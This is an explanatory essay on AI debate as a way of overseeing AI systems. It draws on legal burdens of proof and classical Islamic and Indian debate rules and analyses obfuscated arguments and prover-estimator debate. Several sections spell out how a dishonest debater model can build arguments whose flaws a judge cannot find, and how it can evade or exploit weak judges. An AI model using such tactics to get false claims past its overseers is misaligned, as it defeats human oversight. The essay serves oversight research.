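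Under the corresponding Islamic legal maxim, the claimant must bring evidence and the person who denies the claim must take an oath. A defendant who swore falsely committed a grave sin, and one who refused to swear could lose the case. An AI critic faces no comparable consequence for a false denial unless its developers penalise objections that turn out to be wrong.

Munāẓara also placed the burden of proof on the claimant. *What Do We Do with Arguments?* (Oruç, 2022) cites the Ottoman jurist Ahmet Cevdet, who considered it a fault, called subjugation, to insist on a claim without proving it. Cevdet led the drafting of the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code, which includes the maxim about evidence and oaths.

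It isn't always obvious who is asserting and who is denying. "This program has no dangerous faults" looks like a denial, but it amounts to the same claim as "This program is safe." In 1828, the English logician Richard Whately offered another way to place the burden of proof. He defined a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a position stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it (quoted in Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012, *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*). The burden then falls on whoever disputes that position, however they word their case.

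Whately stressed that a presumption in favour of a position does not mean that the position is more probable. Proposers like those of Elasky and colleagues usually gave right solutions. Developers could still reasonably presume any given solution wrong until the proposer showed otherwise, if approving a wrong one would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### How a burden settles an undecided case

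A court has to give a judgment even when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that burden-of-proof rules make this possible by specifying which party bears the consequences when a fact is not proven.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses an example from ordinary life given by the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If M can't make up his mind, he keeps his money and B wins, so A bears the risk of M's doubt. B would still be unwise to say nothing, because he can't tell how strong an argument M needs.

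Such a rule works only if the judge notices that the question is undecided. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested four AI systems on unemployment insurance cases under Colorado law. When the files were complete, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. Other files lacked facts needed for a decision, so the right response was to defer judgment. GPT 5.2 deferred in 30% of these cases, Gemini 3 in 15%, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM in 8%.

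A burden rule would rarely apply with judges like these, because they seldom regard anything as unproved. However, the prompt asked for a "clear determination", which may have encouraged them to decide, and newer models may do better. SPEC, the method proposed in the same work, scored 89% on complete and incomplete files alike, so the fault seems fixable.

Developers can also give the judge an explicit verdict for such cases, like "unresolved" in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), but they would still need a rule for handling unresolved claims.

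### How sure does the judge need to be?

The harms from the two possible mistakes determine a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the judge has heard. Let C_accept be the harm from accepting a false claim and C_reject the harm from rejecting a true one, including any benefit lost. Correct decisions cause no harm.

Accepting the claim does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_accept. Rejecting it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_reject. The judge should accept when

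(1 − p) × C_accept < p × C_reject,

which rearranges to

p > C_accept / (C_accept + C_reject).

If accepting a faulty code change is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Suppose the judge thinks a change is 80% likely to work. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the judge should reject it even though it probably works. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold falls to 0.5, which is the civil standard of "more probable than not".

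We can also use the formula to work out when a bias towards the critic helps. Compare again the unbiased judge, who approves 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, with the judge who leans towards the critic and approves 60% and 10%. Suppose that 75 of every 100 solutions are correct and the two kinds of error are weighted 9 to 1.

| Policy | Wrong solutions approved | Correct solutions rejected | Total cost |
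|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 25 | 0 | 225 |
| Follow the unbiased judge | 7.5 | 15 | 82.5 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Follow the judge who leans towards the critic | 2.5 | 30 | 52.5 |

At these costs, following the unbiased judge is worse than rejecting every solution. This judge approves 67.5 solutions, of which 60 (89%) are correct, just below the threshold. The judge who leans towards the critic approves 47.5, of which 45 (95%) are correct. If the costs were equal, the unbiased judge would do better, with a total cost of 22.5 against 32.5. Developers can therefore treat a burden on the proposer as a bias and adjust it to the costs.

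In practice, p is hard to know. In the puzzle debates that Elasky and colleagues published, the judge gave each verdict a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Developers could accept only solutions the judge called correct with confidence above 0.9. But this works only if the judge is right as often as its confidence implies, and the judge that invented a special rule for n = 0 was 99% confident.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting claims based only on the checks they pass. Each check has a known limit on the chance that a false claim will pass. Suppose that 75 of 100 claims are true, that true claims always pass, and that a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, independently of the others. After one check, at least about 86% of the surviving claims are true. After two, at least 92% are true, which meets the 0.9 threshold without using the judge's confidence.

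### Is this output safe?

When a mistake could be dangerous, rejection is the natural default. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a man who wants to clean his brother's gutters. His own ladder is too short, and he doesn't know whether his brother's longer one is safe. His life is worth much more to him than clean gutters, so he shouldn't climb the longer ladder without good evidence that it is safe, even if he has no evidence that it is dangerous.

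Some proposals for AI safety follow the same reasoning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains that a safety case is a justification that a system is safe in a particular setting, broken down into smaller claims that developers can test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to not deploying future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Developers should also keep updating the case after deployment, so its acceptance is less final than a court's verdict.

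Another reason to put the burden on the proposer is that it often has easier access to the evidence. Aijaz and colleagues point out that tax authorities ask taxpayers for evidence of their income because taxpayers can supply it more easily. Similarly, the AI system that wrote an output can often explain it with less work than a critic would need to reconstruct the explanation. The same argument sometimes favours putting the burden on the critic. If a critic has found an input that makes a program fail, showing it to the judge takes far less work than a proposer would need to prove that a program has no such input.

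When a claim has several parts, the judge also has to know whether the standard applies to each part or to the whole. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discusses a familiar puzzle about the civil standard. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.7, each meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. The paper argues that the law is not incoherent here, because it requires only that each claim meet the standard separately.

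If a system is safe only when every claim in its safety case is true, each claim needs a higher probability than the case as a whole. With ten independent claims at 0.9 each, the chance that all are true is about 35%. To raise that chance to 0.9, each claim would need a probability of about 0.99. A debate over one claim therefore needs a stricter standard than the final decision, unless the critic is so good at finding the weakest claim that debating it tests the whole case.

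Strictness also has a limit. Developers who treat wrongful rejection as costing nothing get a threshold of 1, and no output can pass.

### Two rival answers

Suppose instead that two debaters defend different answers to a factual question. Aijaz and colleagues compare choosing between such answers to reaching an unexpected fork in the road when late for an appointment. Going left by mistake is as bad as going right by mistake, so neither direction deserves a presumption, and the driver should go the way the evidence points.

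Walton and Macagno call an argument a dispute when each side has a thesis to prove. In a dissent, only one side has a thesis, and the other succeeds by casting enough doubt on it. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were disputes. Each debater received one of two opposing statements and had to defend it without conceding. If exactly one statement is true and the two possible mistakes are equally costly, the judge should choose the statement with a probability above 0.5, and a burden of proof would matter only if both statements were equally probable.

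If both answers could be wrong, each needs its own burden of proof. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle debates, the instructions had the judge give each debater a separate verdict and allowed it to find both incorrect. In one published debate, it found both incorrect, with a confidence of 0.95 each time. But if only one answer can be right and the threshold is 0.9, answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 both fail, so the verdict is "not decided" even though one answer is clearly more likely.

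Developers could presume that accepted expert opinion is correct. Aijaz and colleagues think that someone who makes a surprising or controversial claim should normally have to support it first, because people lack the time to investigate every such claim. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but AI debate is partly meant for questions on which the debaters know more than people do. A strong presumption for expert opinion would make it harder to discover when the experts are wrong. A presumption for the judge's prior beliefs would be worse, because it would protect the errors that debate is supposed to correct.

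### Who chooses the presumption?

Whoever sets the burden of proof largely decides the hard cases. Walton and Macagno discuss a similar objection by the legal scholar Richard Gaskins. He thought public debate increasingly relied on the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong", and skilled advocates won by shifting the burden to their opponents. He also described how the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren shifted burdens creatively to bring about social change.

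Ronald Allen, an expert on the law of evidence, replied that courts have to decide under uncertainty, and that the parties know the standards before a trial begins. This is a good answer to the charge that burdens are a hidden trick, but it leaves open who should choose them. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* treats the choice of a legal standard as a policy question that probability theory cannot settle.

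The threshold formula doesn't remove the problem either, because someone has to estimate the harm from each kind of error. A company that wants to release a product could rate the harm of wrongful acceptance at 1 instead of 9, which would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. Publishing the estimates before the debate would make such a choice visible. It would be better still if someone with no stake in the release made them.

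Another objection is that burdens of proof are unnecessary. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that theorists had too hastily transferred the idea from law to ordinary argument, a mistake they traced to Whately. A Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, can take the objection further. If 75% of solutions are correct, the odds that a given solution is correct are 3 to 1 before the debate. To reach a threshold of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the debate must provide evidence that is three times as likely if the solution is correct as if it is wrong. Telling a judge who knows this to also presume the solution wrong would count the same caution twice.

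This is convincing for the burden of persuasion, at least if the judge can estimate probabilities well. But the calculation assumes the evidence is already available, and someone has to find and present it. Aijaz and colleagues distinguish the duty to have evidence for a view from the duty to provide it in a discussion. They agree that a claim and its denial require equally good evidence if truth is the only aim. But they think it can still be right for one side to provide its evidence first, because time is limited and one side may have easier access to evidence.

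The burden of production could also change how debaters behave. In the human consultancies studied by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. If the judge counts missing evidence against the side that could have produced it, debaters have less reason to hide it. A Bayesian could also account for missing evidence, but a simple rule is easier for a weak judge to apply and for debaters to predict.

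### Limits on bare denial

A critic that has to prove nothing can keep asking for proof, first of a premise and then of whatever the proposer offers in support, until the debate runs out of time. If every unanswered doubt counts against the proposer, the critic can win by asking more questions than the proposer has room to answer.

The instructions in Prasad and Nguyen's debates carry a similar risk because they required each side to address every major opposing argument and treated any dropped argument as conceded. Prakken and Sartor call this kind of duty a burden of contesting. This burden punishes evasion, but it also rewards a debater for making more arguments than its opponent can answer.

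Indian philosophers argued about this problem in connection with vitaṇḍā, or attack without a thesis. The Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second century CE, said that he had no thesis and so could not be at fault. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Nyāya-sūtra*, answered such critics with a dilemma. If they admit to having a purpose or a position, they must defend it and so have given up vitaṇḍā, but if they admit to neither, nobody has any reason to listen to them.

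Jayanta's view that an attack implies a contrary thesis suggests that, in AI debate, a critic that votes to reject a code change must be prepared to defend the claim that the change is faulty. The critic would then be making a claim that could be shown to be wrong. But this rule would be too strict for safety questions, because good reasons to doubt that an output is safe may fall well short of proof that it is dangerous.

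Under the Nyāya account of certainty, a proposer has to answer only the objections that someone has actually raised. According to *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, certainty required good reasons for a position, the defeat of the contrary position and answers to the doubts that had arisen. It didn't require immunity to every future doubt, since people could reopen the question in a new debate.

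Munāẓara limited what a questioner could object to. According to Oruç, the manuals listed six kinds of premise as incontrovertible. Three were binding on both sides: self-evident truths, facts known from very widespread report (such as the existence of a distant city), and statements whose proof is immediately obvious (such as that four is even). Anyone who objected to one of these committed the fault of arrogance. The remaining three, which rest on observation, repeated testing or intuition, were certain only for the person who relied on them. The questioner could object to these, and the claimant would then explain why the premise was certain. A questioner also could not object to a whole argument and all its parts at the same time.

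In the debate about the function that reads dates, the critic could ask the proposer to show that the tests include a leap year, but not to prove that February has 29 days in a leap year. If the proposer said it had run the function and seen the right result, the critic could object because only the proposer had seen that result. The proposer could answer by letting the judge run the function.

This rule depends on the judge recognising what is evident. In a debate about advanced mathematics, the judge might not understand a step that is obvious to both debaters, and a dishonest proposer could call a doubtful step obvious to avoid proving it. Neither the manuals' categories nor a reminder from the proposer would help a judge who couldn't follow the step.

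The murder rule may therefore be more practical for a weak judge. A critic would have to produce some evidence for a specific doubt, and the proposer would then have to remove that doubt. Elasky and colleagues' code judges needed a concrete failing input before they could reject a program, which favoured the proposer more. Their rule presumes that the program is correct, which seems odd when wrong approvals are the worse mistake. But it can keep weak judges from rejecting correct programs on suspicion alone.

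Nobody seems to have compared the two rules with one that lets any doubt count. But the murder rule has an obvious weakness, because a critic may have good reason to believe an argument is flawed without being able to say where the flaw is.

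## What happens when neither side can find the flaw in an argument?

Any rule that requires the critic to name the faulty step fails against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could often produce such arguments. They knew of no remedy, but researchers have since proposed two protocols that avoid the problem, each with a drawback.

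### How a false claim survives recursive debate

In recursive debate, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims that together imply it. The critic picks the subclaim it thinks is false, the proposer splits that one, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. With ten subclaims per split and three rounds of splitting, the full argument would have 1,000 final subclaims, and the judge checks one of them.

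In the prime-counting game, Bob could always choose the right half because he had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe what happens when he doesn't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly convinces both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that (RSA encryption depends on this). So Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten smaller ones, he guesses again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range and rules for Alice.

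Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and she doesn't need to. She can lie with almost no work, while refuting the lie requires a computation that neither debater can carry out. This is the opposite of the 2018 hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works for any false claim in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend F, "this code change works", which is false. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as not and that is hard to check, such as "the change never leaves a file open". She then makes two claims:

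1. A.
2. If A, then F.

In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and Bob has an even chance of guessing which. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way. For claim 1, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Once she has defended both claims, there are four new ones, and exactly one of those is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and Bob's chance of guessing his way to the false one is 1 in 1,024.

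In an ordinary debate, Alice has to choose her subclaims less mechanically. She picks ones that sound relevant, would probably be true if her answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough of these, either her answer is right or Bob has let her assume several falsehoods that she can use.

### The human debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They wanted judges who could reason well but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

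The team found fixes for several other weaknesses, mostly evasion and ambiguity, but not for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they studied.

Honest arguments can be long and fail if a single step is wrong, so the obvious response of distrusting every such argument can count against the honest side too. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for two of their questions, each map had about 30 claims before it was half finished. Where the maps reached claims that a judge could assess, the two sides' probabilities were close, at most about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

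An honest argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, and the other says it must contain an error but can't find it. Every step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be right if it is obfuscated. The judge can therefore tell them apart only by checking a large number of steps, which the debate was meant to avoid.

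The honest debater could try to convince the judge that the opponent's argument is suspicious. This might work in the factoring case. The proof that a primality test is reliable is fairly easy to check, so if nobody has found an error in it, there probably isn't one, whereas nobody would expect to find a hidden factor even if one existed. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that the factoring example would make a real debate fail. They are less hopeful about the physics questions, because an expert's suspicion may come from having seen many similar problems, and the expert may not be able to give reasons that a lay judge can follow. They argue that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

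Barnes and Christiano published examples but no failure rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They still concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could have verified with that power. In complexity theory terms, this reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which one side can write out a proof of manageable length and a judge can check it using random choices.

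### Writing out the whole argument

If the trouble comes from large subclaims that nobody has broken into smaller steps, the rules could forbid them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. The proposer must produce the complete reasoning in steps that a careful person could check. The critic can check all of it, and the judge needs human judgement on only a small part.

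"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is a fixed constant, however long the argument. If a system drafts a legal contract, for example, a person would look at the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. (Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.)

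Well-known theorems show that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but these theorems fail when the verifier must rely on a "black box", something it can consult but not look inside. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. Efficient checking becomes possible again with two competing provers, which is a reason to have two debaters rather than one.

The rule would stop Alice's trick with the factors. To show that her number is prime by ruling out factors, she would have to write out a check of every possible one, and there are far too many. Bob could write out the Miller–Rabin test, which is a short calculation.

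The drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the author of a code change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, that the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. It also excludes any judgement a system makes by trained intuition and cannot set out in steps.

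### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives the critic an easier task. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true. The July 2026 revision of the protocol works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, for example by claiming that a code change works. Bob gives the probability that it does. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
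2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws a set of true and false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then hold. On average, this shows whether his new probabilities fit his earlier one. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses in proportion to it.
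6. Alice picks the subclaim on which the debate continues, and the debaters return to step 2.
7. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she named its direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The rewards grow from round to round, so the judge's decision at the end carries the most weight.

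In step 4, Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, because the subclaims may depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano had already encountered this problem in 2020. A debater may know that one of two claims is false without knowing which. If the debater gives each claim a probability of 50% and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will calculate a 25% chance that both are true. Bob can avoid this error by giving the combination in which both are true a probability of zero.

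Now suppose Alice defends a faulty code change with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that the change certainly doesn't work and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. His figures fit together, because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction Bob's 90% is wrong. If she says it is too low and the judge checks the subclaim at once, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten in which it is true and loses 0.9 in the remaining case. Her average gain is

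0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice says the figure is too high, the signs are reversed and the average is still zero. She earns nothing from the false argument, so Bob, the estimator, wins even though neither debater could find the flaw.

It matters that the reward depends on the size of the error, because a rule that only counted wins would reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time than an honest one who says 98%. In the protocol, a rare large loss cancels Alice's frequent small gains.

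### What the theorems promise

The protocol has two guarantees. The first, **completeness**, is that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is and whatever he says. Here d is the depth of the recursion, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. This guarantee holds if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up and her argument is "stable" (a condition explained below).

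**Soundness** concerns a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make small by doing more computation. An Alice who is right on 70% of questions can therefore earn only about 70% of what a fully honest Alice earns. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can settle her subclaims.

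The soundness guarantee requires Alice to commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his. The proof uses Alice's strategy to construct Bob's, adjusting his probabilities until she can't distinguish them from the truth, which works only if her strategy stays fixed. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first and a follower then gives the best reply. If the conditions for completeness hold for nearly all questions, then in every such approximate equilibrium Alice answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small margin of error. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

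The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. Each adjustment in the construction requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computation. Whether ordinary training would produce a similar Bob is an open question.

Bob's efficiency also depends on how many subclaims Alice splits each claim into. With q subclaims, there are 2^q combinations of true and false, and the bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee that Bob needs little more computing power than Alice is therefore meaningful only if she splits each claim into a few parts.

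The revision corrects a 2025 preprint and changes how Bob states his beliefs. In the preprint, according to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), he gave each subclaim a probability that could depend on the truth of the subclaims before it. In the revision, he gives a single probability distribution over all combinations of true and false subclaims. As Barnes understood the preprint, its stability condition required an error about the main claim to be smaller than the largest error about any subclaim. The revised condition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the revision makes the rewards grow by the same factor.

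### Stability in numbers

Small doubts about individual steps weaken some arguments much more than others. Suppose a mathematical proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and each has an independent 0.99 chance of being right. The probability that the whole proof is right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Now suppose a claim about a program holds as long as at least 60 of 100 tests pass, and each test has an independent 0.99 chance of passing. This claim is practically certain, because at least 41 tests would have to fail for it to be false.

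Unlike this illustration, the formal definition doesn't assume that the doubts are independent, because a dishonest Bob can arrange his doubts in whatever way harms Alice most. Suppose he is wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, however he combines these errors, they change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ × ε.

Against the proof, Bob does best to say that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong. He then needs only a 1% doubt about each step to reject the whole proof, so ρ is 100. Against the tests, assuming that all 100 would in fact pass, he has to say that 41 of them fail together. A 1% doubt about each test then casts at most 1% × 100/41, or about 2.4%, doubt on the main claim, so ρ is about 2.4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the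 favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

An example with ρ = 4 shows how an honest Alice beats a dishonest Bob. Suppose the code change works, and Alice splits her claim once before the judge decides. The starting reward is then worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4, and the judge's decision up to 1. An honest Bob gives the change a probability of 1 and loses 1/16.

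Suppose Bob says 0.2 instead. Alice's starting reward falls to an average of 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125, so he is better off at first. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, his new figures imply that the change works, which is 0.8 away from his earlier answer, and he loses 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 in the check. If he keeps lying to stay consistent, stability means that he must be wrong by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, the judge finds it true, and Bob again loses 0.2. Either way he loses 0.2125 in total, more than three times what he would have lost by being honest.

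With the 100-step proof, Bob would do better by telling the same lie. He could be wrong by only 0.008 about each step and stay perfectly consistent. His total loss would be 0.0125 + 0.008 = 0.0205, less than he would lose by being honest. Setting ρ to 100 would fix this, but the rewards for honesty would become tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. At a depth d of three, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100.

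### Is this the classical right to withhold assent?

Prover-estimator debate resembles the munāẓara rule that let a questioner withhold assent from a premise until the claimant had proved it. In both cases, an argument that nobody can confirm gains nothing for the side that offered it. (This comparison is an inference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss classical debate.)

Bob differs from a questioner in how he answers. A questioner either accepts a premise or asks for proof, while Bob has to say how much he doubts each subclaim and loses reward if he doubts a true one too much. This partly solves the problem of bare denial, where a critic wins by questioning everything. It also lets an honest proposer win without proving every premise. A judge who rejected every argument with an unproved step would reject all obfuscated arguments, but also most long honest ones.

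A questioner also chooses which premise to challenge, but in prover-estimator debate Alice chooses. This could let her steer away from a flaw she knows about, so the protocol relies on Bob knowing about it too. Replying to questions about Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Irving explained that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the material she works from. If Alice were much more capable, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The munāẓara rule has no such requirement, since even a beginner can ask an expert for proof.

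Finally, under the classical rules, a claimant who could not support a premise failed in that particular debate. The theorems for prover-estimator debate instead concern averages over many questions and allow the judge's payoff to be wrong in individual cases. This is acceptable for training, where occasional wrong rewards matter less than the general tendency, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether to accept a single code change.

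### True arguments that the protocol rejects

An honest Alice can know the right answer and know that every step of her argument is right, yet still fail to win, because she needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since soundness doesn't depend on stability. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) agree in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, but add that the protocol is not very useful if a large share of the relevant questions lack stable arguments.

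Barnes thought that this left the original problem largely unsolved. In her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, she praised the technical work but said that the protocol didn't handle the examples from 2020. She wrote that the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge who ignored every argument that might be obfuscated would already avoid accepting false ones. She read the 2025 condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant, because it shows that such arguments threaten only completeness.

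Her objection is largely right about the physics debates, where the honest arguments depended on many steps. But besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol rewards an honest Alice whose argument is stable. How much this helps depends on how often people can find stable arguments for true claims. Barnes herself acknowledged that the honest debaters of 2020 might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

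Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to do this deliberately. If each claim has enough independent evidence, Alice can take a majority vote across the evidence, so that a few mistakes don't change the result. For a code change, she might supply many tests, so that Bob finds the change likely to work even if he doesn't fully trust any single test. But the tests must be independent. If the same misunderstanding shaped all of them, they could all pass on a faulty program. The protocol can't check whether evidence is independent, and if it isn't, a false claim could succeed. Safety therefore depends on whether the judge or the developers can recognise independent evidence, and nobody knows how well people can do that.

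Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, written in a language such as Lean, and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Machine checking would allow the 100-step proof to be accepted, but it wouldn't help with a delicate argument in ordinary language, such as a legal case that depends on every link in a chain of testimony. If such an argument is rejected, developers should at least be able to notice during training that something is wrong, because Alice's average reward would stay below the level that the theorem implies for an honest prover.

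### Experiments so far

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a negative result from what they call the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have the right equilibrium without ordinary training reaching it, and they argue that the small size of their experiment is not the only explanation for the result.

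The experiment was small, however. Both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models decided whether the final claims were true. Training ran for up to 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so at most about 20 times. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

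Guan and Hou also changed the estimator's task. They trained it to match true answers supplied by the larger models, while in the protocol its reward is the opposite of the prover's. Developers couldn't supply true answers to subclaims on the questions for which they need debate. The result is a reason to worry that incentives that look good on paper may fail in training, but it gives little evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable models and the rewards its designers specified.

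Other forms of debate have done better in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that systems trained by arguing before an AI judge became more accurate at mathematics, while a system trained without an opponent improved at first and then got worse. But this result doesn't show that debate can cope with a flaw that neither side can find. The code debates of Elasky and colleagues don't show this either, because a single failing input was enough to expose a faulty program.

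Irving believes that most experiments since 2020 have been too limited to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer studies in which well-trained human judges engage with the arguments in depth. She would ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they do slightly better than a comparison group. Pfau has proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who couldn't see it, would decide whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

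## Can fixed grounds of defeat stop evasion, ambiguity and trickery?

An obfuscated argument succeeds because nobody can find its flaw, but evasion can succeed even when the other debater sees the flaw. Each time the honest debater points to it, the dishonest one changes the subject, the claim or the meaning of a word. Nyāya logicians tried to stop this by listing the faults that lose a debate. Researchers on AI debate encountered the same behaviour in 2019 and tried cross-examination instead.

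### The twenty-two grounds

The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists twenty-two grounds of defeat. The table below sorts them by the behaviour they penalise and adds invented examples from the debate about the function that reads dates. The first four concern the thesis. Srinivasan, in a post on a Hinduism question-and-answer site, gives them in English as violating, shifting, contradicting and renouncing the proposition. Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 03*, explains most of the others.

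| Behaviour | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or abandoning a position (6) | Violating, shifting, contradicting or renouncing the thesis; changing the reason; deserting a doctrine one has accepted | The critic finds a date on which the function fails, and the proposer replies that it only meant dates in ordinary years |
| Unclear, irrelevant or badly organised speech (8) | Irrelevance; meaningless sounds; unintelligible speech; incoherent speech; parts in the wrong order; a missing part; a superfluous part; repetition | Asked about the failing date, the proposer describes how fast the function runs |
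| Failing to respond properly (7) | Failing to restate the other side's case; failing to understand it; having no reply; breaking off on a pretext; returning a charge without answering it; overlooking a fault; alleging a fault that isn't there | The critic cannot say what the proposer's argument was, but rejects it anyway |
| Fallacious reasons (1) | Any reason that only seems to support the thesis | The proposer argues that the function is correct because it runs without crashing, which many faulty functions also do |

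Two of these grounds determine who is at fault when one debater cannot follow the other's argument. If a debater has stated a case three times and the audience still cannot follow it, the debater loses. If the audience follows the case but the opponent cannot repeat it after three statements, the opponent loses. Debaters therefore gain nothing by being obscure or by pretending not to understand.

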